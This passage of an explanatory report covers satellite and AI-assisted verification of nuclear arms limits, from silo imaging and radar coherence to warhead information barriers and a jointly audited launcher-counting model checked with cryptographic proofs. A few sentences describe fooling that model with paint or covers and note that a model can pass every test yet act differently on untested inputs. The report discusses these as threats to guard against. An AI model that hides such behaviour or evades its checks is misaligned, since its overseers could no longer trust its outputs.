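In green light, a satellite 300 kilometres away with a mirror 2.4 metres wide, like the Hubble Space Telescope's, could show details no smaller than nearly 8 centimetres. Showing details of 1 centimetre from the same height would take a mirror about 18 metres wide. Morić and Korda therefore have good reason to argue that satellites could photograph the inside of a silo without revealing much about how the missile works.

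Commercial companies are catching up. Maxar and Airbus sell images that software has sharpened to what they call the equivalent of 15 centimetres, and in 2021 the American company Albedo received a licence to sell real 10-centimetre images from a very low orbit. Until such images are widely available, only countries with excellent spy satellites could do this check with confidence, and they would be reluctant to publish the results. This weakens one of the plan's main attractions, since Morić and Korda want governments to use commercial images so they can accuse a cheater in public without revealing secrets.

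A country could also cheat by putting an inflatable dummy in a silo to make it look full, or a cover to make it look empty. The plan's remedies are to paint the missile's nose in a distinctive colour, light the inside of the silo, and place radar reflectors in empty silos.

### Loading a missile between satellite passes

An empty silo may hold a missile a day later. Loading an SS-18, a very large Russian missile, takes an estimated 12 hours and requires cranes, a missile transporter and guards, all of which satellites can see.

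But satellite orbits are predictable, so a country could load the missile while no satellite was overhead. The longest gap between passes matters more than the number of pictures. Suppose satellites photograph a silo ten times a day. If the passes are evenly spaced, they are 2.4 hours apart, and a 12-hour loading job would overlap with about five of them. If all ten fall within the same ten hours, the crew could finish the job unseen in the other 14. Morić's earlier simulations suggest that commercial satellites alone pass often enough to detect loading.

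The plan would also require each side to announce loading in advance, so an unannounced crane at a silo would be suspicious. A government could still call the work maintenance, but it would have to explain why one missile field needed so much more than the others.

### Counting warheads from orbit

New START's inspectors stood beside a missile and counted the bumps under a cover. In the satellite version, the Americans would choose a missile and a time, and the Russians would take off its nose cone and leave the re-entry vehicles (the cones that protect warheads on their way down) in view until the satellite had passed. Morić and Korda think hosts could leave the re-entry vehicles uncovered, because no satellite could make out their design. That would avoid an old dispute over the hard covers on American Trident missiles, which Russian inspectors said made it difficult to rule out more than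 eight warheads.

Counting this way would need very sharp images. A re-entry vehicle half a metre wide would span fewer than two pixels at a resolution of 30 centimetres and five at 10 centimetres. Morić and Korda reprint a 1996 American table that lists 3 centimetres as the resolution needed to describe nuclear weapon components in detail, including how many there are. Counting a few separate re-entry vehicles is easier than describing their parts, but the table suggests that even a spy satellite's images might not be sharp enough.

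Timing is a bigger weakness. Inspectors could keep the front of the missile in sight while the hosts moved it, whereas a satellite in low orbit has a useful view for only a few minutes. Removing the nose cone takes time, and a crew that can do it unobserved may also be able to remove a warhead and put it back later. The plan tries to prevent this by naming the missile too late for such changes and keeping its front end at the silo. That would make cheating harder, but a fixed camera at the silo would be a better safeguard.

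Above all, satellite images cannot show whether a displayed warhead is real, because a warhead's radiation is far too weak to detect from orbit. An image of six cones on a missile shows only that it carries at most six warheads. Under New START, inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that an object the hosts called a decoy was not nuclear.

An upper bound on the number of warheads is nearly enough to verify a limit on deployed warheads, because a country gains little by passing off decoys as warheads. It would not be enough to verify disarmament, because if a treaty required Russia to destroy 100 warheads, Russia could hand over 100 dummies and keep the real ones.

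The two sides could avoid the problem by assigning a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, as New START did with bombers. But if a missile can carry ten warheads and normally carries four, counting it as ten overstates the force, and counting it as four doesn't stop the owner from adding six more.

### Codes on bombers and launchers

Bombers are much easier to count because they stand in the open. Radar satellites would watch the air bases in all weather, and AI software would detect the aircraft, classify them and count the nuclear bombers. When the sky cleared, the system would point a sharper optical camera at the aircraft it had found. Analysts would read a code painted on each bomber's wings or fuselage and look it up in a shared secret database to find the bomber's type and home base.

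Image-recognition programs still mislabel military objects, but under this division of labour a false alarm leads to only one extra photograph. A missed bomber is more serious, because the second camera might never photograph it. Designers can therefore set the detector to mark anything that looks like a bomber.

The codes would have to be big, but they would fit on a bomber. The simplest computer lettering draws each character on a grid seven dots high, so a letter would have to be at least 2.1 metres tall to be readable at a resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel, or 70 centimetres tall at 10 centimetres per pixel. Without a code, telling nuclear from non-nuclear bombers can depend on tiny details. Nuclear-capable American B-52s, for example, have a fin about 30 centimetres long on each side of the fuselage, which is a single pixel in the best ordinary commercial images.

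Mobile launchers have less room for a code and more need for secrecy. Under the plan, crews would bring launchers out of their shelters at the base so satellites could count them at set times, at short notice or continuously. If a full code would not fit or would reveal too much, the launchers could carry a simple mark that identified only the base. Crews could cover or remove the mark before going on patrol.

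New START had trouble with mobile launchers too. After the Americans announced an inspection, Russia had an hour before it had to lock down the base. American inspectors noticed that this was often long enough to drive launchers out.

Removable marks would leave a similar loophole. Suppose Russia declares nine launchers at a base but has 12. It keeps at least three on patrol and puts the marks on whichever launchers are at home, so the Americans never see more than nine. Individual codes would make this harder, but crews could copy the painted codes. A better check would be to call every launcher in the country home at once, because any launcher still on the road would then be a violation. But an attacker would most like to strike when all the launchers are at home.

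### Comparing two radar passes

New START did not limit stored warheads or warheads for shorter-range weapons. *Inspections without Inspectors* estimates that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 warheads for shorter-range weapons and the United States has about 200. Russia says it stores its shorter-range warheads away from their launchers, but other countries cannot verify this.

Morić and Korda propose watching the roads to the storage sites with radar. A radar satellite records the strength of each echo and also its phase, the point in the wave's cycle at which the echo arrives. The phase depends on the distance to the ground:

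phase = 360° × 2 × distance ÷ wavelength

The 2 is there because the pulse travels down and back. With a wavelength of 3 centimetres, ground that sinks by 1 millimetre changes the phase by 24 degrees.

Software compares two passes by measuring *coherence*, which shows how uniformly the phase has changed across a small group of pixels. In a simplified version, each pixel gets an arrow of length 1 that points at the angle of its phase change, and coherence is the length of the average arrow. Suppose the phase of four neighbouring pixels changes by 24 degrees each. The arrows all point the same way, so the coherence is 1, and the ground has probably moved as one piece. If a truck has churned up the surface, the changes might be 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, so the arrows cancel out and the coherence is 0.

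A map of low coherence can therefore show tyre tracks that are invisible in a photograph. Radar images from the company ICEYE showed military vehicle tracks in fields near a base at Yelnya, in western Russia, before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The same technique showed where vehicles, and possibly people, had moved at an electrical substation in Alberta, Canada, between two passes. The IAEA uses the technique to look for undisclosed activity at nuclear sites.

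Hosts could make the tracks clearer by covering the access roads with compacted sand, which keeps its coherence until something disturbs it. They could also lay metal chains across the road. Vehicles could still drive over the chains in an emergency, but they would shift them and leave a pattern that radar could detect. Wind would not move the chains. Concrete blocks in front of the bunkers would slow any removal and require heavy equipment, giving satellites more time to notice.

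The plan still uses some inspectors, who would first visit sites that a country had declared free of nuclear weapons and confirm that the bunkers were empty. Satellites would then monitor these sites for new construction or large deliveries. Sites that held warheads would be closed to large vehicles unless the owner announced the traffic.

AI software would search the radar comparisons for unusual activity. But a track shows only that a vehicle drove past, and it could have been delivering food. Rain, snow and growing plants lower coherence too. The method is best at showing that nothing has happened. An undisturbed road would be good evidence that a country had not moved its warheads out, which would be valuable in a crisis.

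### What an attacker could learn

Morić and Korda argue that the plan would reduce accidental disclosure of sensitive information, because satellites can capture only limited detail. But an attacker may care more about where a weapon is and whether it is loaded than about how it is built. The table gives a rough assessment of each procedure.

| Procedure | What is new to an attacker | Main danger |
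|---|---|---|
| Counting silos | Almost nothing | Very small |
| Opening a silo | Whether it holds a missile | The attacker can ignore empty silos |
| Opening submarine hatches in port | Whether the tubes are loaded | Small, since the submarine is already visible |
| Exposing warheads | Which missiles carry the most | The attacker can hit those missiles first |
| Reading bomber codes | The identity of each aircraft | Shows which bombers fly and which are under repair |
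| Counting marked launchers | How many are at the base, and which | A strike on the base while they are outside |
| Comparing radar passes | Recent traffic on particular roads | Could reveal launcher routes if used elsewhere |

The steps involving silos are fairly safe if each side opens only a few at a time, because rivals already know where the silos are. A missile without its nose cone is presumably out of action for some hours, but losing one out of hundreds makes little difference.

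Marked launchers are more sensitive. Under the proposal, crews may remove the markings on patrol, which prevents a rival from following a particular launcher by its number. Removing them does much less to hide the launcher, because detection software relies mainly on size and shape. Repeated pictures of launchers in the open would also be excellent training material for that software, since developers have few images of rare weapons. The plan has no rule against using inspection pictures this way, and such a rule would be almost impossible to enforce.

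The greater danger is at the base, where a country that can choose the time of an inspection could have the launchers brought out of their shelters just before it attacks. Continuous exposure would be worse, because that country would always know how many launchers were there. A safer rule would limit each request to one base. If Russia had 100 launchers divided evenly among ten bases, a request would bring out at most ten, and the others could remain on patrol. However, this limit would make hidden extra launchers harder to detect.

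Comparing radar images from different satellite passes has the same double use. With sand and chains outside a warhead store, it helps to show that nothing has left. Outside a launcher base, it could show which forest track the launchers took. The watched country can refuse to put down the sand, but it cannot stop a rival from comparing the images.

When Russia opens a silo for the United States, any Chinese or commercial satellite overhead can also see inside. Morić and Korda suggest keeping the time and place secret and opening the silo only briefly, which should work against satellites that pass over only occasionally.

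### Doubts about doing without inspectors

American officials originally planned a very different successor to New START. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US warheads, intended to keep the treaty's methods and add more intrusive ones, such as new neutron and gamma-ray detectors. These detectors test whether an object contains nuclear material, which satellites cannot do.

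Glaser and Niemeyer (2021), by contrast, write that remote monitoring may complement inspections and make verification more robust, less intrusive and possibly cheaper. The tasks they list for it include searching for undeclared weapons factories and storage sites, where inspectors are of little use until they know where to go.

Morić and Korda claim in places that full cooperation could give as much transparency as New START. Elsewhere they concede that their plan would at first be less likely to detect cheating and that a few hidden warheads could escape notice. The second assessment is more convincing. Satellites could probably verify a limit on silos, bombers and submarines nearly as well as inspectors did. They would be a poor substitute for inspectors in verifying warheads, but still better than the situation now, when neither country shows the other anything.

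The United States would gain more from the exchange, because Russia and China publish much less about their forces. Locking down storage sites would affect Russia more, since it has many more shorter-range warheads. Russia could therefore reasonably ask for something in return.

### China's reasons for secrecy

China has kept the numbers, locations and operations of its nuclear forces largely secret, which helps protect a small arsenal from attack. If China put missiles in 100 of its 320 new silos, an attacker would need 640 warheads to aim two at every silo, but only 200 if it knew which silos held missiles. Opening all the silos to satellites would therefore remove much of this protection, though opening a few would not.

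China also has little political reason to help other countries count its missiles, because it wants them to cut their arsenals first. According to Morić and Korda, China has seen arms control as a way for the two nuclear superpowers to restrain its growth. On 16 October 2026, its foreign ministry said that the United States should first meet its own special responsibility for disarmament, according to the state broadcaster CRI's *외교부 "미국은 핵 군축에 관한 특별 우선 책임 우선 이행해야"* (2026).

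Morić and Korda, citing the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang, expect this to change. As China becomes more confident that its weapons would survive an attack, it may see more benefit in talks on reducing risks. This fits Coe and Vaynman's model, because openness is less dangerous when it no longer exposes a country to a disarming strike. But the build-up that gives China this confidence also alarms the United States, which may respond by adding weapons.

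China and the United States last held formal talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China declined to continue them, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. In 2026, officials from both countries met quietly to discuss the American accusation about Chinese nuclear tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

### The Shenzhen declaration

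No government has adopted the satellite plan, and New START has no successor. Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep the treaty's limits while the two countries worked on a new agreement, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new era of arms control that included China. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reported in December that there were still no negotiations in any format.

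On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen, China, the first time leaders of the three countries had met together. In a joint declaration, they repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

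The declaration set no limits on weapons and gave no timetable. The dialogue has no date, venue or agenda, as Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*. Putin told reporters that the document did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, a Reuters report in The Korea Times (2026).

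Xi showed small signs of movement on arms control. He did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins talks. He also called for ways to communicate in a crisis and prevent misjudgments, according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). But Trump said the same day that China was asking the United States to give up 2,000 weapons, so the demand may only have been missing from the public statement.

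On 20 November, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that the summit could become a starting point but that he saw no grounds to expect talks soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to Lenta.ru's *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению* (2026). He added that it would be rash to treat security as a matter of nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapons were appearing, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). If Russia insists on including those weapons, an agreement will require more than counting silos and bombers.

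Kimball wants the three countries, with Britain and France, to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles. Satellites could check much of the freeze immediately. Checking the warhead promise would require the governments to open their missiles, and even then satellites could count only the cones inside, not confirm which ones contain warheads.

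## AI models that both sides can audit

Under the 2025 satellite plan, each government would analyse the images with its own software. If an American program counts 12 launchers at a Russian base and a Russian program counts nine, neither government has much reason to believe the other's program. The two governments could instead build a *jointly audited model*, one whose data, code and behaviour both sides can examine before they rely on its output.

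No rivals are known to have built an AI model for monitoring nuclear forces that both sides can audit. The closest precedent is a much simpler warhead-inspection machine that scientists from several countries have been trying to design since the late 1980s.

### Machines that two sides must trust

Inspectors checking that a sealed container holds a real warhead would need an *information barrier*, because detailed radiation measurements could reveal the warhead's design. The barrier would show only an agreed answer, such as a green light for "this is plutonium".

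The host, which owns the warhead, must be sure that the machine leaks no secrets, and the inspectors must be sure that its light depends on the measurement and not on a hidden switch. Kütt and Glaser (2019) write in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that after thirty years of research no machine had satisfied both sides at once. Inspectors may want to take the machine apart after it has measured a warhead, when the host least wants them to.

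Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* describes how Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked from 1996 to 2002 on a way for the agency to monitor material from dismantled weapons without learning its secret shape or composition. They chose to check whether plutonium was present, how much there was, and its mix of isotopes. According to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, they never solved the problem of authenticating the instruments.

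Russian and American laboratories continued the work with a machine called AVNG, which Russian scientists built in the closed city of Sarov to jointly written specifications. Its three lights indicated whether plutonium was present, whether its mass was above 2 kilograms, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1. In open mode, for samples that were not secret, the machine also displayed the full measurements.

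The machine had two computers. One controlled the display and received a signal showing whether the container was secret. The other took the measurements and never received that signal, because data could travel only from the measuring computer to the control computer. As Thron, MacArthur and colleagues explain in *AVNG Authentication Features*, correct answers in open mode were therefore good evidence that the machine also answered correctly in secret mode.

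The Russians demonstrated AVNG over three days in June 2009. The American observers sat in a conference room outside the secure area, followed the work by telephone, and watched the video each afternoon. To check that the video was not an old recording, they telephoned requests such as "smile and wave at the camera" and handed over unpredictable objects, including an airline baggage tag, to appear in that day's film. They also chose which plutonium sample the Russians would measure next. *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, reports that the lights showed the correct result every time. This is good evidence that the machine worked on known samples, although the Americans had to judge it from outside the room where it was tested.

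Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. In the first field test, in June 2009, Norway played the nuclear-armed host and Britain the inspector, according to a report by the UK-Norway Initiative (2010). They tested a later version of the device on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012, and wrote its software twice, once in a high-level language and once in a language close to the processor's own code, to see which was easier to authenticate. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) still calls the device a research tool.

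Their exercises also showed that much depends on the procedures around a machine. In 2010 British hosts refused to describe how a warhead container was built, so the Norwegian inspectors could not judge whether the hosts might fool a detector placed beside it. FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes an American and British exercise in which confusion and friction also developed.

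### A detector built from a 1980s home computer

To try to solve the trust problem, Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer whose 6502 processor dates from the 1970s. The chip has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one, and enthusiasts have mapped its whole circuit. Its designers are very unlikely to have hidden a switch in it for cheating at warhead inspections decades later.

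The machine compares each object with a template, a stored measurement of an object that both sides accept as genuine. It records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them by energy into 12 bins. It then adds up a score over all the bins:

χ² = sum of (M − T)² ÷ T

M is the number of gamma rays from the object in one bin, and T is the number in the same bin of the template. If T is 10,000 and M is 10,100, the bin adds 1 to the score, about what chance alone would produce. If M is 11,000, the bin adds 100, which was the limit for the whole score in Kütt and Glaser's test.

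Researchers measured a cobalt source with and without a little caesium added, 150 times each. The scores clearly separated the two. But these were small laboratory sources, and nobody was trying to build a convincing fake.

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a system with no digital electronics. It consists of about 500 resistors, capacitors and other simple parts, each large enough to examine by eye.

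Neither approach will work for image recognition. VGG16, an image-recognition network from 2014, has about 138 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Stored at one byte each, they would need more than 2,000 times the memory a 6502 can address at once. An inspector can read Kütt and Glaser's program, which is about 4,000 bytes long, but reading 138 million weights would reveal very little about what the network does. The two sides would have to base their trust in the model on how they made it and how it performs in tests.

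### Building the model together

Suppose Russia and the United States each declare how many mobile launchers or bombers they keep at each base, and both want the same model to check those declarations against satellite pictures.

The two sides would first agree on a question and the permitted answers. The question could be "Does this picture show more launchers than the owner has declared here?", and the answers "yes", "no" and "cannot tell". They would also need a rule for what happens after a "cannot tell", because otherwise a government could hide its launchers under nets and get that answer every month.

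Next they would assemble the training pictures, some of which could come from commercial satellites and old Open Skies flights. Each government would have to confirm which vehicles in the pictures are its launchers, because nobody else can be certain, and both would check all the labels.

The two governments would then train the model from open code. Training normally starts from random numbers, so each government could supply a secret number and they could combine the two so that neither could choose the starting point. Each would run the whole training on its own computers. If they used the same pictures in the same order and did the arithmetic in exactly the same way, they would get identical models.

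After training, the two sides would freeze the model and compute its digital fingerprint with a hash function, so that neither could change it unnoticed. The scheme for sealing a list of weapon sites uses hashing in the same way.

Each side would then test the frozen model at home on its own secret images, including spy satellite pictures, and would have to report only whether it accepted the model. As with AVNG, test pictures should go through the same steps as real ones. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) expects states to test models privately, and warns that a state might keep quiet if it found that its model could detect a mobile launcher's movements. Private tests could therefore give each government confidence in the model but leave it unsure what the other had learned.

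In daily use, both governments would run their copies on the same picture and compare answers. *DiFR* (2025), a study of how to check a language model's output, addresses the problem that two runs of the same model can give slightly different results even when no one has tampered with them. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. If a computer keeps only three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A difference like this could turn a "no" into a "yes" in a borderline case. The two sides could avoid it by using whole numbers and a fixed order of operations.

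If the copies still disagreed, the two sides could compare their intermediate results. They would start halfway through the calculation, then move to the middle of whichever half contained the first difference, and so on. For a calculation of a million steps, they would need about 20 comparisons to find the first step where the copies differed, and anyone could recompute that step.

Parts of this process have been tried elsewhere, but no rivals are known to have put them together.

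| Step | Closest thing tried | Still only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the question and answers | AVNG's three lights | An agreed question about satellite pictures |
| Assemble images together | Open Skies members could all get copies of the pictures | A shared, labelled set of pictures of launchers |
| Train from open code | Britain and Norway published their device's software | Rivals training one image model |
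| Freeze and fingerprint | Routine for ordinary software | Use on a rivals' monitoring model |
| Test on secret images | Governments test their own models | Both sides testing the same frozen model |
| Run identical copies | Researchers repeat model runs to check results | Use in an arms agreement |

### What a perfect test score proves

Suppose the United States tests the model on 1,000 secret pictures that all show too many launchers, and the model answers "yes" every time. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of no misses in 1,000 independent tests is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent. The United States can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below about 0.3 per cent.

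| Test pictures, with no misses | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The limit applies only to pictures like the ones tested. If 990 of the 1,000 pictures were taken in summer and ten in snow, the test shows only that the miss rate in snow is probably below 26 per cent. A government that wanted to cheat would do so in the conditions the other side had tested least. Measuring false alarms would require a separate set of pictures of bases with the correct number of launchers.

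Governments could take some of the testing rules from commercial AI. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that commercial testing practices are already partly public, and so easier to cite in an agreement than secret military ones.

### When one side will not share the picture

Running identical copies of the model works only if both sides have the image. Russia might be willing to run the model on video from a camera inside a launcher shed, but not to show the video to Americans. The model would then be a kind of information barrier, and the Americans would need evidence that the answer came from the agreed model.

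One option is a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code and keeps the data hidden even from the computer's owner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that rivals could use it to test each other's AI models, because NVIDIA's AI chips already have such a feature. Russia could use the same method to run a monitoring model on its own video. But the paper warns that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a determined government. Russia would also have to trust an American company's chip with pictures of its launchers, and would face the problem Kütt and Glaser described, with billions of transistors to check.

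A zero-knowledge proof, the method proposed for the digital Warhead Passport, would remove the need to trust a chip. Russia would give the Americans a fingerprint of the picture, run the agreed model on the picture, and send the answer with a mathematical proof that the model produces it from that picture. The proof would reveal nothing else about the picture.

Many such proofs use a method called *sumcheck*, because most of the work in a neural network consists of adding up products. Suppose Russia claims that the values of the formula 3x + 2y + xy add up to 11 when x and y are each 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 2, 3 and 6, so the claim is true. The Americans can check it without adding them up:

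1. Russia adds up the y values but leaves x open, which gives 7x + 2. The Americans put in 0 and 1, get 2 and 9, and confirm that these add up to 11.
2. The Americans pick a random x, say 5, for which Russia's formula gives 37. Russia now has to supply the original formula with x = 5, which is 15 + 7y. For y = 0 and 1 this gives 15 and 22, which add up to 37.
3. The Americans pick a random y, say 4. Russia's last formula gives 43, and so does the original formula for x = 5 and y = 4.

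If Russia had claimed 12, it would have had to send a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so the Americans would almost certainly catch the lie if they picked x at random from a huge range of numbers. Checking a sum of only four values this way saves no work, but a sum of about a million values needs only 20 rounds. In a real proof the numbers are secret, so Russia commits to them in advance with fingerprints and adds random masks to what it reveals.

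### What proofs cost

Producing a proof takes far more computation than running the model, though checking the proof takes little. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on a machine with 192 processor cores. An ordinary run took 0.095 seconds. Producing a proof with an existing method took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. Splitting the proof into parts and working on them in parallel cut that time to 30.6 seconds.

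Image models are closer to what monitoring needs. For a version of VGG16, the same technique cut proving time from 67 seconds to 20.6, and checking the proof took less than 3 milliseconds. A picture of a base two kilometres square, at 30-centimetre resolution, would make about 900 tiles of the size VGG16 normally takes. At 20.6 seconds each, proving them all would take more than five hours. That is acceptable for a monthly count but much too slow for reassurance in a crisis, unless the model processes only a few parking areas.

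Proving what an AI model computed is getting faster. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that a system from 2024 takes nearly 15 minutes to prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion weights. They also list a much faster result from the company Attestable, whose system proves 53 tokens (words or parts of words) a second from the 31-billion-weight model Gemma 4 on one graphics chip.

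Some checks take less computation than a full proof but give weaker guarantees. In one, the prover records a fingerprint of all the model's internal values, and the checker asks to see a random few of them. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), recording the fingerprint took 5.8 milliseconds for a model whose full proof took 388 seconds. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), this works because a substitute model that gives sufficiently different answers also has different internal values. The method should catch a company that secretly runs a cheaper model for all its customers, but it may be less suitable for arms control, where a government might need to falsify only one answer a year.

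If both sides have the model and the picture, they can check the output by running the model again, so they do not need a proof. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) reports that proving one block of a language model took 41 seconds and checking the proof took 0.2 seconds, while running the block again took 0.09 seconds.

No proof can show that the picture itself is genuine. Russia could run the agreed model on last year's video of a half-empty shed, and the proof would still be valid. The Americans' baggage tag could help. They would send an unpredictable object for the Russians to place in front of the camera, and the proof would also have to show that the object was in the picture. The Americans would still need seals or inspections to be sure the camera was pointing at the right shed.

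### Copying the model for targeting

Wan, Tefera and colleagues warn in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that a surveillance model can be repurposed for targeting. For example, a model that recognises a rival's launchers to check treaty compliance can also help to attack them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) raises a similar concern about AI research, that joint work on verification could give a rival new capabilities.

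The shared training pictures might be even more useful to an attacker than the model, because the weapons' owner would have confirmed the labels. Sealed hardware could prevent both from being copied, but then neither side could audit them fully. The transparency–security trade-off applies here too, because the model becomes easier to copy as each side is able to examine it more closely.

Narrow training reduces the danger. The two sides could train the model only on coarse overhead pictures of launchers parked at bases, leaving out launchers on forest roads or under camouflage. They could go further and train it to count the removable marks in Morić and Korda's plan instead of the vehicles. Such a model would be almost useless for finding a launcher on patrol, but it would also miss an extra launcher without a mark. An attacker could still retrain a copy with its own pictures, though this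 would take time and data.

The two sides could also agree to use the model only at declared sites. Both countries already declared their bases to each other under New START, which makes this a smaller concession. The rule could not stop either side from secretly using a copy elsewhere, but a copy trained on parked launchers would still produce false alarms among all the trucks on a country's roads.

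Coarse answers help protect a secret picture, provided the question stays fixed. If the Americans could choose a new threshold each time, they could ask whether a shed held more than seven launchers, then, depending on the answer, whether it held more than three or more than eleven, and work out any number from 0 to 15 in four questions. Even the answer to a fixed yes-or-no question could help an attacker if it arrived immediately, so the two sides would probably want to delay it.

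A joint model would probably add little to the threat the United States and Russia already pose to each other, since each has photographed the other's bases for decades. It would be riskier for a country such as North Korea, which has fewer launchers and whose rivals may have fewer good pictures of them.

### Fooling the model, or refusing to believe it

The watched government would also have a copy of the model, and could privately try thousands of paint patterns and covers until the model no longer recognised its launchers. Each side should therefore keep its own analysts and secret software. Testing also cannot rule out hidden behaviour, because a model can pass every test and still act differently on an untested input.

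Human review would give some protection against both problems, but only if people also checked pictures that the model had cleared. A random sample would be enough, as with the MX shelters. If five of 500 pictures were wrongly cleared, reviewing 100 at random would give about a 67 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them.

A government might also reject a verdict that nobody can explain. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that past verification relied on physical measurements that experts could check for themselves. A treaty in force from 1988 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by the pattern of neutrons from their warheads, and any physicist could understand why the patterns differed. Fujimoto and Benz argue that methods for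 explaining how a neural network reaches its answers do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

This objection is much stronger for secret pictures than for shared ones. If the model finds 12 launchers in a picture that both governments have, it can mark them so that people can count them. The two governments would then use the model to choose which of thousands of pictures to examine, and neither would have to trust its answer. With a secret picture, a "yes" would have to be followed by another check, such as a visit or a request to open the shed.

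Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that limits on AI cannot be effectively verified because companies' models are proprietary, and that China would cheat. The objection about proprietary models does not apply to a small model that two governments train from open code. The concern about cheating applies to any agreement, and a joint model would at least make some kinds of cheating harder.

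In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and that technical work should begin before a political opening arrives. *The GPT Dilemma* suggests that the United States and China would have to start sharing test results in less sensitive areas. The United States and Russia could first try a model that counts the cut-up bombers they used to leave in the open for each other's satellites. An attacker would gain nothing from finding these bombers, and both governments already know the correct counts.
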